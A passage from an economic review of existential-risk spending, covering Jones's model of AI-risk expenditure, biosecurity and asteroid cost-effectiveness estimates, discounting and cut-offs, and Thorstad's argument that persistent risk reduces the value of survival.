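A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. The typical American is about 40 and has 40 years left, but will have only 30 left when the risk arrives, which reduces the value to 135 years of consumption. Discounting over those ten years at an annual factor of 0.99 reduces it to 122. Since money can remove at most half a percentage point of risk, people should be willing to pay 0.5% of 122, or 0.61 of a year's consumption, to remove that half point.

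The best level of spending is the one at which giving up another pound costs as much welfare as it saves:

exp(ks) = k × willingness to pay × (1 − s)²

The left side rises as people use up the easy reductions in risk. The last term reflects a μ of 2, which makes each remaining pound matter more as consumption falls. The solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

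**Best yearly spending when one assumption changes, as reported by Jones**

| Assumption | Share of GDP |
|---|---:|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
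| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

If spending is very effective, the total is lower because less money is needed. For the last row, Jones adds a generation as large as the present one and values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. Lengthening the loss horizon further would raise spending much more slowly than it raises the expected burden. If the stakes were a thousand times the baseline, the formula would give 77% of GDP, only about five times the baseline spending (own arithmetic).

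Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and optimal spending was zero in only 12.8% of the simulations.

### Raising the discount rate

Jones varied most of his assumptions but kept the discount factor at 0.99. This factor applies to welfare, so δ and h together come to about 1% a year. The official American rates of 3% and 7% are for money, so using them to discount welfare is a harsh test.

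Spending nothing is best if even the first pound spent would bring less than a pound of benefit. Jones's approximate condition for this is that ξT × willingness to pay is below 1. At baseline the product is 5 × 0.61, or about 3.

**Effect of the discount factor, with the value of life held fixed (own arithmetic, except the spending shares at 0.99)**

| Annual discount factor | ξT × willingness to pay, T = 10 | Spending, T = 5 | Spending, T = 10 | Spending, T = 20 |
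|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 3.05 | 16.9% | 15.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.97 | 2.49 | 15.1% | 13.6% | 7.7% |
| 0.93 | 1.63 | 11.5% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

Spending stays above zero throughout. The discount factor has a limited effect because it applies only to the wait before the risk arrives. With a ten-year wait, the factor would have to fall below about 0.89 to bring the product under 1. A longer wait increases its effect, and with a 20-year wait and a factor of 0.93, the product is only just above 1.

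Like Shulman and Thornley, Jones does not discount each year after the catastrophe separately. Doing so would cut the product at 0.93 to 0.67 and optimal spending to zero (this report's arithmetic). Jones's approach is easier to defend, because what people pay for safety presumably already reflects their impatience.

### A mismatch of units

The published spending shares fail a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of income per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of its cost (own arithmetic).

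The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. One unit of income is ten years' GDP in the formula for risk, but one year's GDP in the value of a life. If both use one year's GDP, T drops out of the condition for zero spending, which becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1. The baseline product is then 0.3 instead of 3, and optimal spending is zero at all three discount factors.

The case for large spending therefore needs a higher risk than 1%, or more effective measures.

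**The same model with consistent units, T = 10 (own arithmetic)**

| Annual discount factor | Lowest risk that justifies any spending | Best spending at 5% risk | Best spending at 10% risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 2.4% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 0.97 | 2.9% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| 0.93 | 4.4% | 1.4% | 9.1% |

The published baseline is correct for a risk of 10%, and a risk of 5% still justifies some spending at every discount rate. But in most of the simulations with risks below 2%, optimal spending would be zero.

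Moving from the lowest discount rate to the highest less than doubles the risk needed to justify spending. People disagree far more about the risk itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects estimates ranging from under 0.01% to over 95%, though many of them cover a longer period than ten years.

Estimates of how much spending reduces risk also differ widely. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's model, the same sum, about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, would cut extinction risk by 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's figures, which cover a wider set of dangers, therefore imply that spending is 20 times as effective as Jones assumes. If that were true of the first projects in his model, some spending would be worthwhile even if the risk were 0.12% (own arithmetic).

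In an August 2025 talk, Jones presented the same baseline but concluded more modestly that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. With consistent units, his baseline returns only 42 cents on the first dollar (own arithmetic). The $100 billion could be well spent only if the risk is greater or the best projects are much better than the baseline assumes.

### Growth against risk

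The spending model assumes that people will develop AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether they should develop it if it would make everyone much richer but might kill them all.

In the simplest version of that model, the discount rate cancels out. Growth and extinction both affect every future year, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion. The answer depends on μ instead. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, each year of using it brings a 1% risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. With μ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and brings a 33% total risk of extinction. With μ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, it should not start using the AI in either case.

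In a second version, AI can also lengthen lives, and the whole risk comes at once. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking to get an AI that makes consumption infinite overnight. When μ is 2, even infinite consumption has limited value, because welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

**Largest extinction risk worth taking, with μ = 2**

| Discount rate minus birth rate | AI does not affect mortality | AI halves mortality |
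|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate makes society more cautious. Much of AI's benefit comes early, because people would eventually have become rich without it, while extinction would destroy the distant future too.

If AI also halves mortality, a lower discount rate makes society willing to accept more existential risk. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In the bottom row, this faster growth makes the future worth about 11 times as much, enough to outweigh a 91% chance of losing it (own arithmetic).

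That result depends on treating additional people as a benefit, which person-affecting views reject. Jones answers a narrower objection, that the result requires endless population growth. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles once and then stays constant. In that case, a utilitarian who does not discount would still accept a risk of up to 50%.

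### When the catastrophe comes

Growiec and Prettner study similar choices at discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. They ask how much risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept in exchange for rapid growth, and how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk. The planner gives up this consumption every year forever, whereas Jones's spending lasts ten years.

**Planner's choices if AI raises growth to 30% a year, from Growiec and Prettner**

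| Discount rate | Immediate risk accepted, μ = 1 | Immediate risk accepted, μ = 1.5 | Consumption given up to avoid certain extinction in 100 years, μ = 1 | Consumption given up to avoid a 10% risk now, μ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | almost all | almost all |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | almost all | 98% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 92% | 87% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 27% | 81% |

The discount rate matters most for payments to avoid extinction a century away. Raising it from 3% to 5% cuts that payment from 92% of consumption to 27%, but barely changes the payment to avoid an immediate risk. The discount rate has far less effect than μ on the risk a planner would accept.

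Growiec and Prettner prefer a μ of 1.5 and conclude that society should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk is below 0.28%. That figure depends heavily on how they value life. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. With μ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If they used Jones's six instead, the acceptable risk at a 3% discount rate would rise from 0.28% to about 16% (own arithmetic).

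Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that awareness of extinction risk can discourage prevention. If the population is constant and parents care about their descendants as much as themselves, the model's discount rate equals the catastrophe hazard, h. People who think the danger has grown will therefore care less about the future and invest less in protecting it.

They allow one exception, for measures that people expect to work, because these lower both the danger and the discount rate. This exception covers much of Jones's case, because spending in his model acts directly on the risk, and a higher p₀ always makes that spending more worthwhile. The paradox applies more clearly to other dangers, which Jones would include in the discount factor.

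### Objections to the spending model

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but questions most of its parts. Lashkari doubts the comparison with Covid-19, whose deaths and costs were much clearer than those of an AI catastrophe. Climate change may be a closer comparison, and the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it even though its probabilities are better understood.

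Lashkari also doubts the surveys of AI researchers, because people judge small probabilities badly and critics say the questions were framed around existential risk. Jones could reply that his 1% is only a fifth of the lower median. With consistent units, though, he needs a risk of at least 2.4%, which leaves much less room for error. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption of such work, that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Someone who doubts it too can use a lower p₀, but may then find that no spending is worthwhile.

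The model also treats safety spending as separate from AI development. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI advances, so evaluating them means counting any benefits of AI that people would lose or get later. Some safety work might also increase the risk, a possibility that Jones's simulations leave out, although they do allow for spending that has no effect. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that many people working on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse.

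Lashkari also objects that the model assumes known probabilities and a single decision, when people will learn more about the danger as AI develops. If a cautious planner prepares for the worst plausible case, uncertainty about the size of the risk could justify spending more, while uncertainty about how well the spending works would justify spending less. The prospect of learning more is a reason to wait for better evidence, provided that the evidence arrives before the catastrophe.

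In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but questions whether governments value survival as highly as Jones's model assumes. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence lowered each American's chance of dying in an impact over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

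Low spending does not prove that people care little about extinction. Chevalier suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and a 2023 survey found strong support for asteroid defence. She also notes that, for both dangers, a country pays the whole cost of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit. Jones does not say who should pay. If ξ refers to world GDP, a country with a quarter of that income gets only a quarter of the protection from spending the same share of its own GDP. If it acted alone and counted only its own citizens, any spending would be worthwhile only above a risk of about 9%, instead of 2.4% (own arithmetic).

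## Asteroids and engineered pandemics: life-years over a million years

Chevalier judged asteroid defence by the lives of Americans now alive. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, also counted everyone an impact would prevent from being born. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the same approach for diseases that could kill everyone. Both found that a year of life costs very little to save, mainly because they counted about a million or more future years at full weight.

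### Asteroid defence

Matheny assumed that the population would be 10 billion and that, without an impact, humanity would last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did. Extinction would then mean losing 16 quadrillion life-years (1.6 × 10^16). According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Matheny estimated that a deflection system would cost about $2.50 per life-year.

Because so many life-years are at stake, the system can be good value even if it barely reduces the risk. At $2.50 per life-year, a billion dollars saves 400 million life-years on average, which requires reducing the chance of extinction by only one in 40 million. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago. If an impact of that size happens once every 66 million years and would kill everyone, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 660,000, and removing less than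 2% of that risk per billion dollars would be enough (own arithmetic). The plan was hypothetical, as Newberry notes in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, so its effectiveness was an assumption.

The price rises in proportion as the present weight of the future falls.

**Price of Matheny's asteroid defence, if the spending and the impact both come now (own arithmetic, except the first price)**

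| Future years counted | Present weight, in years | Price per life-year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.6 million years, undiscounted | 1,600,000 | $2.50 |
| 1,000 years, undiscounted | 1,000 | $4,000 |
| All years, discounted at 0.1% | 1,000 | $4,000 |
| All years, discounted at 1% | 100 | $40,000 |
| One generation of 40 years, undiscounted | 40 | $100,000 |
| All years, discounted at 5% | 20 | $200,000 |

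Rich countries usually consider it reasonable to spend less than $100,000 to gain a year of healthy life. Asteroid defence would just meet that standard even if humanity had only a generation left. It would fail at a 5% discount rate, because that rate gives the whole future half the weight of that one generation.

### Three estimates of biological risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate the price of a life-year as

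C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a century of protection, N is the expected number of extinction events in that century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the fraction of the risk that the protection removes.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie set C at $250 billion, roughly what it would cost to bring health care for people and animals everywhere up to minimum international standards and keep it there. The World Bank estimated that this would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics, but they assume it would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone who designed a disease to kill everyone would probably design it to defeat medicine. They set L at 10^16 life-years, or 10 billion people for a million years.

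N is much harder to estimate, and the paper uses three methods. One is an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median estimates were a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Nobody had tested how good the participants were at forecasting.

Another method starts from laboratory research on dangerous viruses. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the yearly chance that a laboratory accident in the United States would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply the result by four to include other countries. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

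They also extrapolate from past attacks and wars. In records of chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern holds for attacks far larger than any yet seen, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. With one attack a year and a 10% chance that one this deadly leads to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

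**Price per life-year of protection against biological extinction (1,000-year and 40-year rows: own arithmetic)**

| Future years counted | Survey | Laboratory research | Past attacks and wars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million years, undiscounted | $0.125–$5 | $31–$1,600 | $18–$50 |
| 1,000 years, undiscounted | $125–$5,000 | $31,000–$1.6m | $18,000–$50,000 |
| 40 years, undiscounted | $3,100–$125,000 | $780,000–$39m | $450,000–$1.3m |
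| Discounted at 1% | $770–$30,000 | $190,000–$9.7m | $110,000–$310,000 |
| Discounted at 5% | $1,300–$52,000 | $330,000–$16m | $190,000–$500,000 |

Over a million years without discounting, every estimate is far below the $100,000 threshold. At 1%, only the survey's estimates are below it, and the same is true at 5%. The decision therefore depends much more on whether the analyst discounts at all than on whether the rate is 1% or 5%. It depends just as much on the risk, since the highest estimate of N is 12,500 times the lowest.

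Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that with discounting and their lower risk estimates, ordinary health care is better value. They still prefer preventing extinction to preventing small biological attacks. If the same $250 billion prevented only attacks that kill up to 100,000 people, each life-year saved would cost at least $250,000, or at least $25 million if it prevented only the smallest attacks.

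### Why 1% and 5% give similar prices

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's published cost per life-year is only 1.7 times as high at a 5% discount rate as at 1%. Discounting the benefits alone should make it five times as high, because a million years discounted at 5% have a fifth of the weight they have at 1%. But they also discount future costs, and a higher rate reduces the present value of a century of spending.

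The reconstruction below comes close to their figures. It spreads the $250 billion evenly over the century but treats the whole century's extinction risk as if it occurred today.

**How discounting raises the price of a life-year (own arithmetic)**

| | 1% | 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present weight of a million years | 100 years | 20 years |
| Rise in price from this alone | 10,000-fold | 50,000-fold |
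| Present value of the $250 billion | $158 billion | $50 billion |
| Rise in price after discounting costs too | 6,300-fold | 9,900-fold |
| Rise in the published survey prices | about 6,100-fold | 10,400-fold |

If the published prices were calculated roughly this way, they are too low. Spending in 2090 mostly protects people against dangers after 2090, so its benefits should also be discounted because they come later. With the risk spread evenly over the century, the survey's range becomes $1,250 to $50,000 at a 1% discount rate and $6,250 to $250,000 at 5% (own arithmetic). At 5%, the protection then costs more than the $100,000 threshold if the risk is at the lower end of the survey's range.

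Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that protection is worth buying, even for someone concerned only with the near term, if the risk exceeds 0.0001 a year, or about 1% a century. By this report's arithmetic, their prices at 5% imply a much lower threshold of about 0.03% a century, or about 0.13% once the risk is spread out.

### Stopping in the year 3023

An analyst can also limit the weight of the distant future by ignoring benefits after a certain date. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, does this in the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model it released in 2023, which compares work on extinction risk with work on global health and animal welfare. By default, the model counts no benefits from extinction-risk work after 3023, though users can choose a later date.

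The stated reason is the "extreme uncertainty of the future". For the first thousand years, the model assumes that the Earth's capacity limits the population. After that, it assumes that people can settle other solar systems, and the result depends mostly on how fast they spread and how long they survive. Nobody knows either number, but even a small chance of rapid expansion produces an enormous expected value.

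A long horizon also makes the results unstable. The model runs 150,000 simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. In most of them a project makes no difference to whether humanity survives, but in a few it prevents extinction and in a few it causes it. When the future is long, those few cases dominate the average, which swings between positive and negative from one set of simulations to the next. It settles only after billions of simulations.

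Laura Duffy's analysis for Rethink Priorities (2023) uses a much shorter horizon of 120 to 180 years to test whether extinction-risk work is worthwhile for the next few generations alone. Her benchmark, the Against Malaria Foundation, supplies bed nets and averts about 19 DALYs per $1,000. A project that lowers existential risk by 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars averts about ten times as many. In her most cautious scenario, the project averts only 13 DALYs per $1,000. It has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 45% chance of increasing the risk.

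For the project that does ten times as well as bed nets, each extra year before the cut-off adds about 1.2 life-years per $1,000 if the population stays at eight billion. The total per $1,000 is 180 life-years with a cut-off at 150 years, 1,200 at 1,000 years and 1.2 million at a million years (own arithmetic). The project beats bed nets if the cut-off is later than about 16 years.

The value of the health systems in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation depends far more on the cut-off. Even with a 2% extinction risk, the $250 billion lowers the risk by only 0.00008 percentage points per billion dollars. According to Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, researchers in the field typically expect an effective project to achieve a reduction of 0.001 to 0.1 points for the same money. The health systems would match the bed nets with a cut-off about 2,400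 years away, or 95,000 years away if the extinction risk is 0.05% (own arithmetic). They would therefore rank below bed nets under a default cut-off of 1,000 years, but far above them under the million-year count.

The model behind a donation fund that Rethink Priorities launched in 2026 lets users give a separate weight between 0 and 1 to each of six periods, the last of which covers everything more than 500 years away. The last weight can easily decide the result. If humanity survives for a million years at a constant population, giving the final period a weight of 0.01 makes it count about 20 times as much as the first 500 years at full weight (own arithmetic). A staff member confirmed that any weight meaningfully above zero for the final period makes the scores for extinction-risk work very large. The fund limits this effect by dividing its money according to 14 worldviews, some of which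 give the far future no weight.

### A cut-off and a discount rate with the same total

A 1,000-year cut-off and a 0.1% discount rate both give a constant population's future a total weight of 1,000 present years, but they distribute that weight differently over time.

**Present weight given to each period, in years (own arithmetic)**

| Years from now | Cut-off at 1,000 years | Discounted at 0.1% |
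|---|---:|---:|
| 0–100 | 100 | 95 |
| 100–500 | 400 | 298 |
| 500–1,000 | 500 | 239 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 0 | 233 |
| 2,000–10,000 | 0 | 135 |
| After 10,000 | 0 | 0.05 |

The two methods give almost the same loss for extinction this decade but diverge for later catastrophes. If everyone died 999 years from now, the cut-off would count one lost year, whereas the discount rate would count a loss worth 368 present years. This matters for a danger that builds slowly, such as nuclear waste that stays harmful for millennia, because a cut-off gives no reason to prevent harm in year 1,001.

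The cut-off and the discount rate also give different totals if the population grows. At 0.05% growth a year, the total equals about 1,300 years at today's population with the cut-off and 2,000 with the discount rate. At 0.1%, the cut-off gives about 1,700, but the discounted total has no limit, because the extra people in each later year exactly offset its lower weight (own arithmetic). For someone who thinks people may settle other planets, a cut-off is far more effective at limiting the total.

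If the cutoff date stays at 3023, people in 3022 will have to treat extinction as the loss of a single year. If it moves forward every year, the analyst keeps adding years that earlier calculations treated as worthless. A constant discount rate avoids both problems because the relative weight of any two future years never changes.

Rethink Priorities gives uncertainty as its reason for the cut-off, but uncertainty does not suddenly become total after a thousand years, so a gradual decline in weight would represent it better. The cut-off is easier to defend as a practical choice, because it is simple to explain and change, and it keeps a few extreme simulations from determining the result.

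### Can anyone change the distant future?

The calculations by Matheny and by Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that if people prevent extinction this century, the benefit lasts for a million years or more. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) examines the objection that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Human societies may be chaotic, so differences too small to measure today could lead to completely different outcomes later. Tarsney also finds it hard to name anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their own choices even a few centuries ahead.

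If later events have a fixed chance each year of cancelling what a project achieved, the project's expected benefit shrinks over time as if it were discounted. At a 1% chance per year, a benefit that would otherwise last a million years lasts only about 100 years on average.

The main reply is that the rate of fading is also uncertain. If the effect has a 99% chance of fading at 1% a year and a 1% chance of lasting the full million years, the expected benefit is still about 10,100 years, and 99% of it comes from the chance of a lasting effect. The two cases contribute equally when the chance of a lasting effect is about 1 in 10,000, and below that the fading case contributes more (own arithmetic).

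Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritising the far future looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value and accept tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. On some plausible views of the world, though, the case depends heavily on those tiny probabilities, so people who refuse to stake large sums on them need evidence that a lasting effect is reasonably likely.

In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) doubts that such evidence exists. Grilo finds that a project's effects fade to nothing over time wherever researchers can measure them accurately, as in global health, and therefore approves of the 3023 cut-off. Preventing extinction in 2049 might only delay it until 2050, and it need not make a future of a million good years noticeably more likely.

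Fin Moorhouse answered with the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, whose only escape is a dangerous week on a life raft. Anyone who survives the week can expect to live for decades more, so a small improvement to the raft is worth far more than an extra week of life. Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly pointed out that preventing a death in even a very short period can add a lot to life expectancy, unless the person would have died moments later.

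As these replies show, extinction is unusual because nobody can reverse it. Preventing it therefore has a lasting effect if humanity then survives by its own efforts. A school or a clinic, by contrast, has to keep producing benefits for its effect to last, and other people might have built it later anyway. But the life raft comparison depends on the danger being mostly confined to the journey. If the shore is equally dangerous, as the philosopher David Thorstad thinks it may be, surviving the week is worth much less.

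Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* raises a different difficulty, that saving lives today might also have lasting effects. It studies how a change in today's population affects the long-run population, and concludes that in standard population models, preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective.

Suppose each child saved by a bed net grows up and has descendants who keep the population one person larger for a million years. Saving a child costs about $3,900, based on Duffy's figure for bed nets and 75 years of life lost per child. Spread over a million years, that is about 0.4 cents per life-year (own arithmetic), far below even the 12.5 cents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate for biological protection at the highest risk.

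One child's descendants may not increase the population permanently. If land, food or housing limits how many people can live at once, extra births in one family may mean fewer in others, and the population will return to the level it would have reached anyway. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make this assumption when they hold the population at 10 billion. The assumption may well be right, but it means that preventing extinction is credited with a million years of benefits, while saving a child is credited with only one lifetime.

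## Thorstad's objection: lasting danger lowers the value of survival

The million-year counts depend on the assumption that if humanity survives this century, it will probably go on surviving. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), argues that people who think the present danger is great have little right to assume this. If extinction risk stays high, humanity will probably die out soon after any catastrophe it escapes, so escaping one gains little time.

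The argument sets pure time preference to zero and gives future people full weight. Only the catastrophe hazard, h, limits the value of the future. h should still exclude the catastrophe that a programme prevents this century, but it should include similar catastrophes that could strike in later centuries.

### A safe century adds a century

If h is constant, humanity can expect to last another 1/h years on average. Suppose a programme removes all risk for T years and changes nothing afterwards. Humanity is then certain to survive those T years and can expect another 1/h years after them. The expected future rises from 1/h to T + 1/h, a gain of T years whatever h is. If h is 1% a year, a safe century raises the expected future from 100 years to 200. If h is 0.01%, it raises it from 10,000 years to 10,100.

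If the programme only halves the hazard for T years, the expected future is

(1 − exp(−hT/2)) / (h/2) + exp(−hT/2) / h

The first term is the expected number of years lived during the programme. The second is the chance of reaching its end, multiplied by the years expected after that. Subtracting the original 1/h leaves a gain of

(1 − exp(−hT/2)) / h

which is never more than T/2.

**Expected years gained at a constant hazard (own arithmetic)**

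| Yearly hazard | Expected future without action | Removing all risk for a century | Halving the hazard for a century | Preventing a 0.1% chance of extinction now |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 | 49.9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 48.8 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 39.3 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 50 | 100 | 31.6 | 0.05 |

Removing all risk for a century is still worth 800 billion life-years at today's population. But that is the most any programme limited to this century can achieve, and it is far below the quadrillions of life-years that Matheny counted.

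The last column shows why pessimism can weaken the case for safety. A programme that prevents a fixed 0.1% chance of extinction gains 100 times as much when the hazard is 0.01% a year as when it is 1%. A pessimist can reply that a large risk is probably easier to reduce. If the same money prevents ten times as much risk when the risk is ten times as large, the two effects cancel and the programme's value doesn't depend on the level of risk.

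Thorstad's model, which builds on one by Toby Ord, divides time into centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth four centuries like the present one, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Even lasting improvements add little when the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would add the value of only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it to 2% would add 45 centuries.

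High risk can therefore replace pure time preference as a reason to discount the future. Someone who sets δ to zero but expects a constant 20% risk of extinction per century values the whole future at about 450 times the value of the present year (own arithmetic). Calculations that count only people alive today hardly change, because few people have more than a few decades left. The same risk shortens the expected remaining life of a person with 40 years to live by only about 4% (own arithmetic).

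### What halving the risk gains

Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, estimated the gain from halving all human-made extinction risk between 2026 and 2125. Their main range of hazards, taken from published expert guesses, runs from about 0.07% to 1.5% a year, or 7% to 77% over a century. They found that halving the risk adds 35.24 to 49.08 years to humanity's expected survival. The formula above gives 35.4 and 49.1 (own arithmetic).

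With 8.4 billion people, that is 296 to 412 billion life-years. The paper's money figures are less reliable, because one passage values the gain at $1,315 to $1,831 trillion and another at $3,582 to $4,988 trillion.

Tseng and colleagues were surprised that the gain barely changed across horizons of 10,000, 50,000, 370,000 and 1.6 million years. At these hazards, humanity can expect to last only 70 to 1,400 years. Even at the lowest hazard, its chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 1,500 (own calculation), so extending the horizon further adds almost nothing.

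The horizon should matter at much lower hazards, but their method obscures this. They calculate the average extinction date using only the cases in which humanity dies out within 1.6 million years, then rescale the probabilities of those cases to add up to one. At a hazard of one in a billion a year, this discards the 99.8% of cases in which humanity lasts longer. Extinction is about equally likely at any date in the remaining cases, so the average is around 800,000 years however small the hazard is.

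**Gain from halving the hazard for a century, in years (own arithmetic)**

| Yearly hazard | Rescaled to cases of extinction within 1.6 million years | All cases, counting years up to 1.6 million | All cases, no horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 million | 26 | 7 | 50 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 25 | 0.08 | 50 |

If the annual hazard is one in a billion, halving it for a century reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 20 million. This is worth about a month if the count stops at 1.6 million years, but 25 years under the rescaled method. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that their figures depend on extinction happening within the horizon and that the difference may be large at low hazards. At discount rates above 0.0001% a year, their method gives negative benefits at some levels of risk, which they attribute partly to the truncation.

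### Biosecurity when other dangers remain

A small cut in extinction risk can seem more valuable than it is when the period it covers is unclear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that the cut would have to apply to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance, one in a hundred million, of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century (own arithmetic).

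Thorstad also recalculates Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost per life-year saved by protecting against biological extinction, this time allowing for other dangers. If these bring the total risk to 20% per century, the expected future is about five centuries instead of the 10,000 centuries in the original estimate, and each life-year costs about 2,000 times as much to save.

**Price per life-year if $250 billion removes 1% of this century's biological risk (Thorstad's figures, except the survey prices at 1% and 20%: own arithmetic)**

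| Total extinction risk per century | Survey | Laboratory research | Past attacks and wars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignored, as originally published | $0.125–$5 | $31–$1,600 | $18–$50 |
| 1% | $25–$500 | $3,000–$150,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |
| 20% | $250–$10,000 | $60,000–$3.1m | $35,000–$100,000 |

At a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's own range for the survey has an upper end of $1,000 per life-year, because Thorstad uses 0.5% as the lowest estimate of biological risk, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 0.05%. Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes save a life-year for about $100. Biological protection costs more than $100 per life-year on every estimate at this level of total risk.

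### Growth in people and welfare

The future is worth more if each century is better or more populous than the last, but high risk limits this effect too. Thorstad compares several patterns of growth. The tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one if value grows linearly, 100 times as much if it grows quadratically, and 1,000 times as much if it grows cubically, as it might if people spread through space in every direction.

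**Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries like the present one, from Thorstad**

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Faster growth makes the result more sensitive to risk, because more of the value lies in centuries that humanity may never reach. Steady percentage growth has the same effect. If the population grows by 0.05% a year, a safe century is worth 205 years at today's population when the hazard is 0.1% a year, but only 108 when it is 1% (own arithmetic). If the growth rate equals or exceeds the hazard rate, the total value has no limit. Thorstad considers such endless growth implausible. At 2.1% a year, world income per person would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

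In Tarsney's model of space settlement, if people spread at a tenth of the speed of light, work on extinction risk beats global health spending as long as the hazard is below 1.34% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would need about a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away. At that slower pace, the hazard has to be below 0.145% per century.

The population might also shrink. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If each of them lives 75 years, they will live as many years in total as a population of today's size would in about 190 to 280 years (own arithmetic). Extinction would then prevent little more than a few centuries of life at today's population, even if humanity faced no other danger. Raising the birth rate might matter more than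 preventing extinction, at least for someone who sees extra people as a benefit.

### A time of perils

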